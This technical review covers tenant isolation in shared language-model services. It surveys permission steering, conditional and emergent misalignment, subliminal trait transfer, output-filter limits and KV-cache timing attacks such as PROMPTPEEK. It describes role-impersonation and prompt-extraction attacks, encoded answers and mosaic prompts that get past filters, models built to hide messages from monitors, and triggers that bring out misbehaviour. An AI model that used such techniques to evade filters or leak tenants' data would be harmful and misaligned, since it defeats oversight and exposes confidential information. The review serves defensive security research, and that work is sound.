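Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, began with the observation that different permission statements in a prompt push a model's hidden state (the numbers that represent the text inside the network) in consistent directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of this movement. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and makes the push directly. In its more successful version, the new hidden state is

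h′ = h + α Rᵀ(Wz + b − z), where z = Rh

R extracts the chosen directions from the hidden state h. W and b are a small set of trained numbers for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the change to h.

The researchers tested this on questions about hospital records, with four roles and four permission levels for each. These are the percentages of answers that disclosed something beyond the user's level:

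| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access rules | 97.0 | 96.8 | not reported |
| Rules in the prompt | 42.2 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| PERMIT | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Llama answered permitted questions about as well as it did with rules in the prompt, and Qwen answered them much better. The attacks were fixed prompts, such as an instruction to pretend to have administrator privileges. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and say that an adaptive attacker might do better. The hospital record remains in the context, so the wording of an answer could still depend on it, as in the experiments with secret numbers.

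Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a related method that needs no training. They average the hidden states for each department's sample questions to get an "anchor". If a new request's hidden state is close to the user's own anchor, the model answers normally, and if it is very far away, the model refuses. In between, the software pulls the state toward the user's anchor c_p and pushes it away from the forbidden anchors c_j by adding

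v = α(c_p − h) − β Σ_j (c_j − h)

One experiment used 11,000 invented questions for five departments. Prompts that impersonated another role succeeded 8–10% of the time against the trained model, compared with 28–31% when the rules were only in the prompt. An attacker who can try repeatedly would probably still succeed.

The evidence for the steering itself is weaker. The violation rate was 1.3% both at the chosen value of α and with α set to zero, and 2.0% both at the chosen value of β and with β set to zero. Much of the protection may therefore come from the refusals. The violation rate also counts restricted terms in the output, so it can miss paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues expect difficulty with topics that departments legitimately share and with answers that combine information from several departments. They tested only single questions, not conversations.

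### Reducing what the model can compute

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, object that prompts, filters and steering all leave the model's full abilities in place. They let the operator reduce those abilities for each request. Their method replaces a weight matrix with a sum of simpler pieces,

W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

where each B is a column and each A is a row. The operator chooses g, the number of pieces to use. A lower g leaves the network with a smaller range of possible computations, and restoring the full number brings back the full model. Simply cutting pieces from a finished model ruins it, so the researchers fine-tuned the pieces to work at many values of g.

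Reducing g in selected layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, lowered its scores on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology together, with little effect on other subjects. The authorised setting exists only in the operator's software, so users have no key they could steal. But Rauba and colleagues accept that adaptive prompting or further fine-tuning might recover a suppressed ability. The method also seems too coarse for rival tenants. Firm A's bids and Firm B's bids belong to the same subject and require the same skills, and nobody has shown that removing pieces of a matrix can suppress one firm's figures without affecting the other's.

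### Whether trained behaviour stays with its tenant

Training changes a model's behavior as well as its knowledge. An operator might train a shared model to negotiate aggressively for Firm A and cautiously for Firm B, using the firm's name in the prompt to distinguish them. The model might learn to rely on the name or on some other cue that happens to fit the training data.

The most informative experiments concern bad behaviour, which is easy to count. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. With one of their training sets, the models behaved this way only when prompts resembled the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined how common such hidden conditions are.

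The researchers first trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were. The model had extended what it learned from fish recipes to other questions about fishing and the sea.

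They then mixed insecure code with examples of helpful conversation, and asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of code:

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
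| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

An operator who tested only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the good examples had fixed the problem. Code-like prompts could also bring out misbehaviour when the model was trained on up to 10,000 good examples after the insecure code instead of alongside it.

In inoculation prompting, the developer deliberately sets up a condition by giving the bad training examples a statement that makes the behaviour acceptable, for instance that cheating is allowed on this coding task. The developer hopes the model will connect the behaviour with the statement and behave well when the statement is absent. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used the technique to train its production models.

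With three sets of bad training examples, inoculation prevented misbehaviour in ordinary tests. But the inoculation statement itself then triggered the misbehaviour, as did harmless prompts with a similar form, even ones that meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

This is a problem for an operator that uses a tenant's name as the condition. "You are assisting Firm A" and "You are assisting Firm B" have the same form, and the firms' contracts are far more alike than a fishing trip and a recipe, so behaviour trained for one firm could easily appear for the other. However, these experiments measured misconduct, and nobody has yet repeated them with milder behaviour such as a negotiating style.

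Training can also teach a model to refuse too narrowly. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original questions refused every restricted medical question from the training source but only 1% of those from medical exams. Klisura's team saw a milder version of this problem when refusals learned on one set of databases transferred poorly to another. For access control, refusing too narrowly is more dangerous than refusing too broadly, because the model answers restricted questions of unfamiliar kinds. In either case, tests that resemble the training data won't reveal that the model learned a different boundary from the one the operator intended.

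### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Behaviour can also reach another tenant through text that appears to have nothing to do with it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model (the teacher) has some trait and generates unrelated data, and a second model (the student) built on the same base picks up the trait by training on that data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

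1. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

When the animal was the wolf, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. A content filter could not have prevented this, because the training data contained only numbers.

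One explanation is that the model's probabilities for different tokens are entangled, so making certain digits more likely also makes "wolf" more likely. Another group found that the effect depends on the few positions where teacher and student would have predicted different tokens, and that leaving those positions out of training eliminates the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the channel is fragile. The effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and did not appear in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with a prompt that named it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when given the same prompt, but in 0.9% when given Qwen's usual one.

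These conditions are less reassuring for a service with many tenants than for the field in general. LoRA is the usual way to make a tenant's adapter, and transfer for several animals, including eagles and owls, peaked at rank 64, the rank Harvey and Jayaraman's team used. An operator is also likely to begin every request with the same standing instructions, so the prompts in training and use would match.

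If the operator includes harmless-looking answers written for Firm A by a model with Firm A's adapter in Firm B's training data, Firm B's adapter could acquire some of Firm A's habits, even though the training set contains none of Firm A's documents. The proof of isolation for separate adapters does not cover this case, because it assumes that Firm B's training data doesn't depend on Firm A's files. The remedy is to give generated text the same restrictions as everything that shaped it, including the adapter, and to keep it out of other tenants' training data. These experiments transferred a preference, and they provide no evidence that a specific fact such as the $410 million ceiling can be transferred the same way.

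### Hidden and absent

A user may be unable to tell whether a model has never processed a secret or is withholding it. Rauba and colleagues showed the internal difference with a small model, Pythia-1B, which they trained to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. When they then told it to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead, its accuracy fell almost to chance. But a simple classifier that read its internal state could still recover the right judgement nearly as often as the model normally gave it, so the model had worked out the answer and withheld it. When the researchers greatly reduced the number of matrix pieces in use, the classifier failed too, which suggests the model was no longer working out the answer.

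Even then, the ability was missing only from that one computation. The remaining pieces were still in the operator's memory, and a mistake in the setting would have brought them back. None of the methods that train private data into shared weights, including the one whose rearranged weights resisted fine-tuning, makes that data absent in the sense that noninterference requires.

How much this matters depends on what the other tenant can do. The better methods leaked in a few per cent of tests or fewer against a curious user who can only type questions. Most of these methods are untested against someone who can fine-tune the model, copy its weights or obtain a key, and keys in the prompt have performed poorly. For rival law firms, it is safer to keep each firm's secrets out of shared weights. Inside one firm, a trained gate could reasonably supplement ordinary access control. Saha and colleagues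 and Sun and colleagues both recommend using their gates as a supplement.

If Firm A leaves, the operator can delete a separate adapter but can't remove what shared weights learned from Firm A's files without retraining them. Revoking Firm A's key would leave the $410 million ceiling in a model that Firm B still uses.

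## Experiments and theory on output filters

An operator can add an output filter to any model, because most filters need only the text of the finished answer. If a bug puts Firm A's memo into the context for Firm B's question, or if a model with shared weights outputs confidential information, the filter may still stop the $410 million figure from reaching Firm B.

### What a filter examines

The simplest filters look for exact strings, such as a sentence from a protected document, or for patterns, such as a dollar sign followed by a number. Named-entity detectors are small trained models that label the names, dates and amounts of money in a text. Similarity filters convert the answer and the protected documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then flag the answer if its numbers are too close to a document's. The most flexible filter is a second language model, which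 checks the answer against a written policy.

Suppose the memo contains the sentence "Our client will pay at most $410 million." The table shows the likely result when an answer to Firm B repeats the sentence, paraphrases it or draws a conclusion from it.

| Filter | Copy of the sentence | "Their ceiling is a little over four hundred million" | "We suggest bidding $415 million" |
|---|---|---|---|
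| Exact string | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Named-entity detector | Flagged | Probably flagged | Flagged, like any other price |
| Similarity to the memo | Caught | Probably caught | Probably missed |
| Second model with a policy | Caught | Probably caught | Probably missed |

The named-entity detector flags all three, but it would also flag every harmless sentence about money, so a firm that advises on acquisitions would soon switch it off. The second model can catch the paraphrase if its policy forbids discussing what rival bidders will pay. The recommendation would not break that policy, because it is the advice Firm B asked for.

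### Blocking exact copies

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a nearly perfect filter of the first kind to find out what it would miss. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence stored from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

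The runs were stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally flags one that was not stored. For a training collection of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it held only runs that were repeated often. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

With the filter on, the models could no longer reproduce any run of text stored in it, but they still produced close copies. Without being asked to evade the filter, they changed a punctuation mark, misspelled a word or wrote "&" for "and", and then continued the memorised passage. In a separate count without the filter, including close copies as well as exact ones increased the number of passages that the models appeared to have memorised by up to a factor of two.

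Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Copilot still reproduced a well-known function when the prompt used a different naming style, and it sometimes changed capital letters or spaces in ways that got the code past the filter.

This kind of filter works even less well for a bid ceiling than for code. "$410 million" is shorter than ten tokens, so the model could give the figure as a direct answer. If the operator set the filter to match shorter runs, it would also block many ordinary phrases. The memo may also occur only once in the training data, and then the smaller Bloom filter would not contain it.

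String filters work better when the protected text is long and the attacker wants all of it. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, blocked any reply that contained the whole system prompt or a long enough piece of it. They tested three attacks on five models with three sets of prompts. With the filter on, the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time in 40 of the 45 combinations, but 32% of the time in one.

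In the same experiment, instructions not to reveal the prompt stopped every attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but let 65–75% succeed on Gemma 2. The filter never let more than 21% succeed on Gemma 2, so it depended less on how well the model followed instructions. However, Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply closely matched the full prompt. A reply that gave away one sentence, which is all Firm B needs, would usually have counted as a success for the defence.

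### Judging against a policy

Companies already use data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools, which look for sensitive material before it leaves the organisation. Many rely on patterns and named entities. Park, Kim and Shim (2026) write in *PolicyGuard* that these tools are good at finding credit card numbers but can't tell a working password from an example in a manual. In their own system, a language model uses a 106-line policy in plain English to decide whether to allow a text, block it or send it for review.

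In a final test on 927 prompts, PolicyGuard stopped 355 of the 368 that contained something sensitive (96.5%) and 17 of the 559 that didn't (3.0%). Both the written policy and the choice of model affected the results. With a one-line instruction instead of the full policy, the same model stopped 60.1% of the sensitive prompts. With the full policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1% of the sensitive prompts and 14.7% of the others.

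PolicyGuard checks what programmers send to a coding assistant, not what the assistant sends back, so these figures are only a rough guide to output filters. Real leaks would also be much rarer than in the test. Suppose Firm B receives 10,000 answers a month and ten of them contain something from Firm A's files. At PolicyGuard's error rates, the filter would stop nine or ten of the leaks along with about 300 harmless answers, so a reviewer would find one real leak in every 32 alarms.

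False-alarm rates also vary with the kind of text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught 99.91% of attempts to extract a system prompt. The detector raised no false alarms on one collection of ordinary conversations but flagged 6.7% of another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined detectors for a different task, finding malicious instructions. One flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless data that software tools returned to agents in two benchmarks. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on its own tenants' answers.

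### Filters that take account of the user

PolicyGuard applies one policy to everyone, but tenants need a filter whose decision depends on the recipient, because Firm A's lawyers may see a figure that Firm B's must not. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter with rules from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Each user had a role, such as wizard or cleric, and could ask only about spells available to that role. A language model checked each answer against a description of the role.

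Of the 389 test questions, the system should have blocked 261 and answered 128. The error rates below follow from the reported precision and recall for Qwen2.5 14B, which performed best of the four models.

| Where the system checks access | Forbidden questions answered | Legitimate questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the question | 40% | 25% |
| Model checks the answer | 13% | 29% |
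| Model checks both | 9% | 28% |
| Ordinary software checks document labels before the model answers | 2% | 25% |

With this model, checking the answer worked much better than checking the question, but the reverse was true for DeepSeek-R1, whose output filter missed 56% of what it should have blocked. Lorenzo and colleagues say the results suggest that the method is approaching the maturity companies need. That seems too optimistic when tenants are rivals, because if each attempt had an independent 13% chance of getting through, a lawyer who asked three times would have about a 34% chance of getting an answer.

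The last row probably understates the advantage of ordinary access control. The labels failed in some cases because the model had learned the game's rules in its general training and answered without the documents. A base model that has never trained on Firm A's files could not have learned about the bid that way. Lorenzo and colleagues warn that the method may not suit settings where even a few missed leaks are unacceptable.

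### When blocking an answer gives it away

A filter that compares Firm B's answers with Firm A's memo lets the memo affect what Firm B sees. Suppose the filter blocks any answer containing Firm A's real ceiling and releases answers containing other figures. Firm B can propose a figure, ask the model to include it in a reply, and learn from a refusal that the guess was right, even if the model never had access to the real ceiling.

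*PromptKeeper* identifies this problem in filters that protect system prompts. It points out that refusing is a reasonable response to dangerous content, but privacy requires that the user cannot tell whether the filter has acted. When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it therefore writes a new answer using a harmless dummy prompt of similar length. If the user asked the model to repeat a guess at the system prompt, the new answer would repeat it whether or not the guess was right.

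To detect leaks, PromptKeeper calculates the average log-probability the model gave the tokens in its answer. It then checks whether this number is more typical of answers written with the secret prompt or without it. In the main experiments, its creators set the threshold to let through about 5% of leaking answers. The method needs the model's probabilities as well as its text, so they tested it only on open-weight models.

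PromptKeeper makes more sense for a system prompt, which the model needs for its ordinary work, than for rival tenants. The equivalent remedy for tenants is to answer Firm B again without Firm A's memo in the context, but Firm B never needs that memo, so the operator could leave it out the first time.

### The same words from a different source

Bhatt and colleagues make a more basic objection to output filters. A DLP tool can examine what an answer says, but it can't determine whether the answer came from data the user isn't allowed to read.

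Suppose newspapers have published estimates of $360 million, $410 million and $450 million for the manufacturer's sale price. Firm B asks for a realistic upper limit, and the model replies, "Press reports suggest about $410 million." The model may have chosen that estimate because it seemed the most reasonable, or because it matched Firm A's memo. The request x and the answer y are identical in both cases, so a filter that calculates its decision as F(x, y) must treat the cases alike. It either lets the memo influence Firm B's advice or blocks a fact that anyone could read in a newspaper.

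Releasing the published figure can also do harm, because the memo has made the model more likely to pick it. Giving the filter a copy of the memo would not help, since the figure matches in both cases. The system would need a record of what the model had in its input when it wrote the answer, which the labels in FIDES provide.

Bhatt and colleagues add that an output filter often has no information about who will eventually read the text, as with Alice's email to Bob.

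Some traces, such as the shifts in random numbers and the subliminal learning described earlier, are also invisible to anyone judging the text. When Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded lists with near-copies of the PIN, their accuracy in the test with four PINs fell only from 77% to just over 73%.

### Disguised answers

Several theorems set limits on what any filter can do, but they mainly concern dangerous content. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues consider a user who tells the model to write its answer in a code. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter doesn't know the code. They also treat a coded version of a forbidden answer as forbidden.

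Suppose the filter allows some answer a and blocks some answer b. A code can swap a and b and leave every other text unchanged. A user who knows the code and receives a can read it as b, so the filter has to block a as well. The same argument applies to every allowed answer, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

The assumptions about the model and the user are fairly realistic for a determined tenant. Fairoze and colleagues trained an attacker that made leading models encode a secret number in an innocent feature of a reply. The assumption that the filter doesn't know the code is weaker, because an operator can also let the filter read Firm B's request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover filters that examine requests and answers together. The proof also doesn't apply to accidental leaks, where nobody has asked for a code.

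The same paper uses Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, to argue that no filter can reliably judge what every possible program will do. This matters if an answer contains code that might be malicious, but it has little bearing on whether an answer reveals Firm A's ceiling. The theorem also strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

### Harmless answers that add up

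Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains forbidden information by combining answers that are each allowed. Firm B might learn in separate conversations how much Firm A's client can borrow, how much cash it plans to keep and what savings it expects from the purchase. None of these answers contains the ceiling, but Firm B could combine them to estimate it well. In the worst case, a user can extract a secret one bit at a time through a filter that permits only two different replies.

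The attack assumes that the attacker knows how to combine the pieces, which can be difficult for complicated software but is easy for a single number. It also assumes that the filter judges each conversation without access to the others. An operator with known tenants can avoid that restriction by keeping a history of each tenant's requests, but it would still have to recognise which harmless answers add up to a secret.

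Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much such answers reveal. If an attacker's probability for the correct forbidden conclusion rises from p₀ to p₁, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The unit is bits when the logarithm is base 2. If Firm B first gives the correct ceiling a probability of 5% and later 60%, the leakage is 0.60 × log₂ 12, or about 2.2 bits.

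The paper proves that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. It then describes a filter that achieves a chosen ε by sometimes withholding the answer. If the worst possible request would leak L bits on average, the filter releases the model's answer with probability

t = ε / L

and otherwise returns something uninformative. Honest users pay for this protection, because the usefulness of the service to them also falls to a fraction t of what it was. Suppose the operator wants to limit Firm B to one bit over 100 answers, so ε = 0.01, and the worst request would leak two bits. Even if the dependence term is zero, t is 0.005, and Firm B would get a real answer to one request in 200.

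This trade-off is severe for dangerous knowledge, because the facts that help someone make a weapon also help students and doctors. It is much less of a problem for rival tenants, because Firm B loses nothing when the operator keeps Firm A's memo out of Firm B's requests. The theorem describes the trade-off in filtering a model that already has the secret.

### Answers that no efficient filter can recognise

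Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit that comes from cryptography. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a long time. The standard version requires the calculation of

r^(2^T) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Everyone else has to square a number T times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help.

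Ball and colleagues construct a malicious model that uses a sealed puzzle in place of the random numbers that normally decide which tokens it chooses. The puzzle looks random, so the answers look like those of an honest model, but someone who knows the method can recover the puzzle from them. If such puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish the two models' answers, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

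The theorem also needs a definition of harm, so Ball and colleagues assume a "harmfulness oracle", which stands for an answer's effects in the real world. The oracle can open the puzzle and determine whether the message inside is harmful, but the filter has no access to the oracle.

Cryptographers widely accept that time-lock puzzles exist, so that assumption is reasonable for any service. The other two assumptions fit tenant isolation poorly. An operator would not normally deploy a model built to smuggle messages, although Ball and colleagues cite evidence that some models behave deceptively without anyone designing them to. Harm here means that Firm B learns the ceiling, but Firm B also has limited computing power. If no filter could open a puzzle, Firm B could not open it either without the primes or some other key.

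Ball and colleagues prove related results for filters on requests, including one in which the user and the model share a secret key. That result could matter if an operator let Firm B fine-tune a model that also held Firm A's data, since Firm B might be able to train a key into the model. For an ordinary service, the disguised answer that Glukhov and colleagues describe is the more practical worry, because it requires only a model that follows instructions and a user with a code.

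### What filters are good for

Filters can still be useful against mistakes despite these theorems. A lawyer at Firm B who asks an ordinary question isn't using a code or combining answers from several conversations. If a search bug brings up the wrong memo, the model may well quote it, and even a string filter could catch the quotation.

Filters also take fewer resources than retraining a model. Park and colleagues improved their policy in about 15 minutes, and the typical check took 0.67 seconds. But in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of models that guard a password, a simple string check on users' messages raised the false-alarm rate by about two percentage points. Removing sensitive details instead of blocking the whole text can cause other errors. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a payments company's filter on prompts sent to outside models, gives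 the example of a model that has to apply an age limit after the filter has hidden the date of birth.

The same company logs what its filter detects for security monitoring and audit, and it treats the filter as a way to reduce exposure, not as a guarantee. Logs would be especially useful alongside separated contexts. An operator could put a distinctive, meaningless string in each tenant's documents and search the answers given to other tenants for it. A match would almost certainly mean that the separation had failed, and the filter could detect it without a copy of the memo.

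A filter can be exact when the output has a fixed structure. Ordinary software can check the SQL queries discussed earlier, for example, without the second model that Klisura's team used. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar point about a model that may return only answers from a pre-approved list. Software can check every answer against the list, but the model then behaves much like a large lookup table.

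Even then, the choice among permitted answers can carry information. If Firm B's assistant may return only clause numbers from Firm B's own library, a model with Firm A's memo in its context could still recommend clause 12 when the memo's ceiling is high and clause 14 when it is low.

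## Laboratory attacks on shared serving software

An output filter checks the text of an answer to Firm B, but Firm B can also measure how long the answer took to start. Separate contexts and adapters don't control this delay, because both firms' requests still share a queue, a KV cache and chips.

### How prefix caching works

Prefix caching is the reuse of stored keys and values between prompts that begin with the same text. In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, the software cuts each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and gives every block a lookup key:

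k₀ = H(block 0)

k_j = H(k_{j−1}, block j)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that is in practice unique to that input. Each block's lookup key depends on the previous block's key, so two prompts share the key of block j only if they are identical from the first token to the end of that block. The software finds the longest run of blocks it already holds and processes only the rest.

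Reusing a token's cached keys and values doesn't change the answer, apart from possible rounding differences, because they depend only on the text up to that token. They don't depend on who sent the text, so a match saves time for any tenant. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured the saving with a 7-billion-weight model on one Nvidia A100 chip. When two prompts shared an opening of 2,119 tokens, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. With a shared opening of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

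### What one fast reply reveals

Suppose both law firms use the same drafting tool. Its form asks for the target company and the client's maximum price, and the tool puts these near the top of the prompt, before about 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. Firm A enters the manufacturer's name and $410 million. A few minutes later, somebody at Firm B enters the same name several times, with a different price each time.

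| Price Firm B enters | Blocks that match Firm A's prompt | Approximate time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| $390 million | Only those before the price | 150 ms |
| $400 million | Only those before the price | 150 ms |
| $410 million | All of them | 33 ms |

Firm B can tell from the fast reply that someone has recently submitted this form with this price, even though the reply's text contains nothing confidential. The speed doesn't identify Firm A, but few other people would be pricing a bid for the same manufacturer that week.

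Firm B gets only one clean test of each price, because its own request puts that price in the cache and the next attempt will be fast whether or not the guess is right. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) calls this cache pollution. The time saved by a correct guess also depends on where the price appears in the prompt. If the price came at the very end, a correct guess would save the work on a single block, which is less than a millisecond at the speeds Addagada measured.

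The attack is practical when the attacker knows the form and has to guess only the value missing from it. According to Addagada, reconstructing a completely unknown block of 16 tokens might take about 10⁸³ guesses, but an eight-digit account number in a known form has only 10⁸ possible values. A bid ceiling in round figures might have a hundred plausible values. Checking one particular value takes one request, regardless of block size.

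### PROMPTPEEK

In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues recovered entire prompts from a shared cache. They tested their attack, PROMPTPEEK, on SGLang, another open-source serving program, running Llama 2 13B on a single A100.

The attack used the order of the replies, not their speed. By default, SGLang first served the waiting requests that shared the longest opening with text in the cache, so a correct guess at a user's next token was answered before the wrong guesses. Because SGLang compared prompts token by token instead of block by block, the attacker could recover one token at a time, using a second language model to suggest likely candidates.

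The experiment covered attackers who knew nothing about the prompt, those who knew the template but not what the user typed into it, and those who knew the user's input but not the template. A customer who wants to copy a vendor's secret instructions is in the last group. The table shows the percentage of prompts, or of their unknown parts, that the attack recovered completely.

| What the attacker knew | Fill-in-the-blank prompts | Role-playing prompts | Single instructions |
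|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 78 | 90 |
| The template | 94 | 99 | 99.7 |
| The user's input | about 55 | 98 | 99.5 |

The counts behind the "about 55" total 190 prompts, although the collection had 180. The paper's headline success rates of 95%, 99% and 98% for the three levels are higher because they include partial recoveries. A partial recovery can still do harm, since the recovered half of a memo may include the price.

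Knowing the template also reduced the number of guesses the attack needed. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. For a health-planning form, the attack recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. These counts exclude the filler requests the attack also needs.

Conditions in the laboratory favoured the attacker. Wu and colleagues obtained the results in the table with only one simulated user sending prompts. In a separate test, the attack recovered shorter pieces of text once more than about 200 users shared the chip, because their requests pushed the victim's text out of memory. The attacker also couldn't choose a victim, although a template that includes a client's name would make the victim easy to recognise. The experiments used one machine. A large service has many, and the attacker's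 request must reach the one that holds the victim's text. Some services send each request to whichever machine has the best match in its cache, which would take the attacker's request to the right machine.

### Keys that belong to one tenant

The most direct defence makes the tenant's identity part of the first lookup key. Addagada's version, KVGov, published in August 2026, calculates

k₀ = H(σ, block 0)

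where σ is a code that the server derives from the tenant's identity and a secret of its own. Every later key depends on k₀, so if Firm B sends exactly the same text as Firm A, none of its blocks match. The calculation adds 1.3 microseconds per request, and vLLM already offers the mechanism as an option.

In Addagada's simulations, the success rate of three attacks fell from 100% to 0%. Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works, and that the security claim rests on the properties of the hash function. One of the simulated attacks is called PROMPTPEEK, but it compares response times, so it isn't the attack Wu and colleagues ran. The argument for the defence still holds, because without a match a request gets neither a faster reply nor a better place in the queue.

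The main drawback of separate caches is that tenants can no longer reuse each other's cached work, an effect Addagada did not measure. Other estimates vary widely. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving every user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 8–39% with Llama 2 70B, and by 118% with DeepSeek-R1 in long conversations. Sun and Xiao found that a service that shared its cache only within each account kept up to 95% of the throughput of full sharing.

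The effect of separating users depends on whether the reusable text comes from other users or from the same user's earlier requests. In one collection of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, 63% of the text could be reused between users and none within a user's requests. In a collection of long conversations, 9% could be reused between users and 31% within a user's requests. Law firms return to the same contracts and continue the same conversations, so they would probably lose comparatively little from separation.

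Addagada also suggests adding σ at the first private block instead of the very first block, so that tenants can still share standard instructions. With 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this should keep about 93% of the benefit of full sharing. That figure is a projection from other measurements. The approach would also require somebody to decide where the private text begins.

Tenant-bound keys don't separate people inside a tenant. If everyone at Firm A shares one σ, Chen can test guesses about prompts that Ana and Ben sent from the other side of the ethical wall. Each security domain therefore needs its own σ. Sun and Xiao would go further and isolate every request unless its sender opts into a group, partly because planted instructions could make an agent probe other requests from the same account.

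A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Adding σ to a lookup key does not change how similar two questions are, so the operator has to give each tenant a separate index instead. According to Addagada, an earlier attack called InputSnatch recovered 43–100% of its targets from such caches across 13 areas of law.

### Sharing only what looks harmless

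Chu and colleagues tried to keep more of the benefit by sharing only text that contains nothing sensitive. Their system, SafeKV, revised in February 2026, treats every new block as private at first. Pattern rules look for items such as phone numbers, a small language model checks what the rules miss, and the model that serves the users classifies the uncertain cases. A block that passes is shared with all users.

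In long conversations, the extra wait compared with full sharing fell from 50% with a separate cache for each user to 12% on Qwen3-235B, and from 118% to 34% on DeepSeek-R1. Throughput was 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as with separate caches.

Chu and colleagues report that their defence worked in more than 94% of the periods they tested, on average. In the rest, an attacker could tell a match from a miss. The small model was right about 97% of the time on ordinary examples but only about half the time when earlier conversation made a passage sensitive. The larger model did much better on such passages but checked fewer than 8% of requests, so a passage that the small model confidently misjudged would never reach it.

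SafeKV also monitors how users access each shared block and makes the block private again if the pattern looks like an attack. In a test with five-second windows, the attacker's AUC fell to about 0.5 after the block became private. The paper contradicts itself about the trigger, describing it as an unusually high ratio of users to matches in one place and an unusually low ratio in another. Under either rule, a rival who wants to confirm one price may need only one request, which would reveal the answer before any pattern appears.

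For law firms, the definition of "sensitive" is a more basic problem. SafeKV looks mainly for personal information, so it may miss a sentence like "Our client will pay at most $410 million", which contains none. An operator could add deal code names to the list of blocked words, but somebody would have to remember to do this for every deal.

*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), by much of the PROMPTPEEK team, divides the text more finely. Its system withholds only the sensitive tokens and shares the passages between those tokens, even when the passages appear at different places in two prompts. The table compares the system with a server that shares nothing.

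| Test collection | Time to first token, no sharing | With CachePrune |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about scientific papers | 797 ms | 273 ms |
| Questions about stories | 1,675 ms | 705 ms |
| Meeting summaries | 1,554 ms | 342 ms |

Answer quality fell slightly on the first two collections and stayed the same on the third. However, the test conditions favored high speeds. Before each test prompt, the researchers sent a near-copy with only the sensitive words changed, so most of the text was bound to match. They also lacked suitable data to compare these speeds with those of a server that shares within each tenant, which is the realistic alternative and would be faster than sharing nothing.

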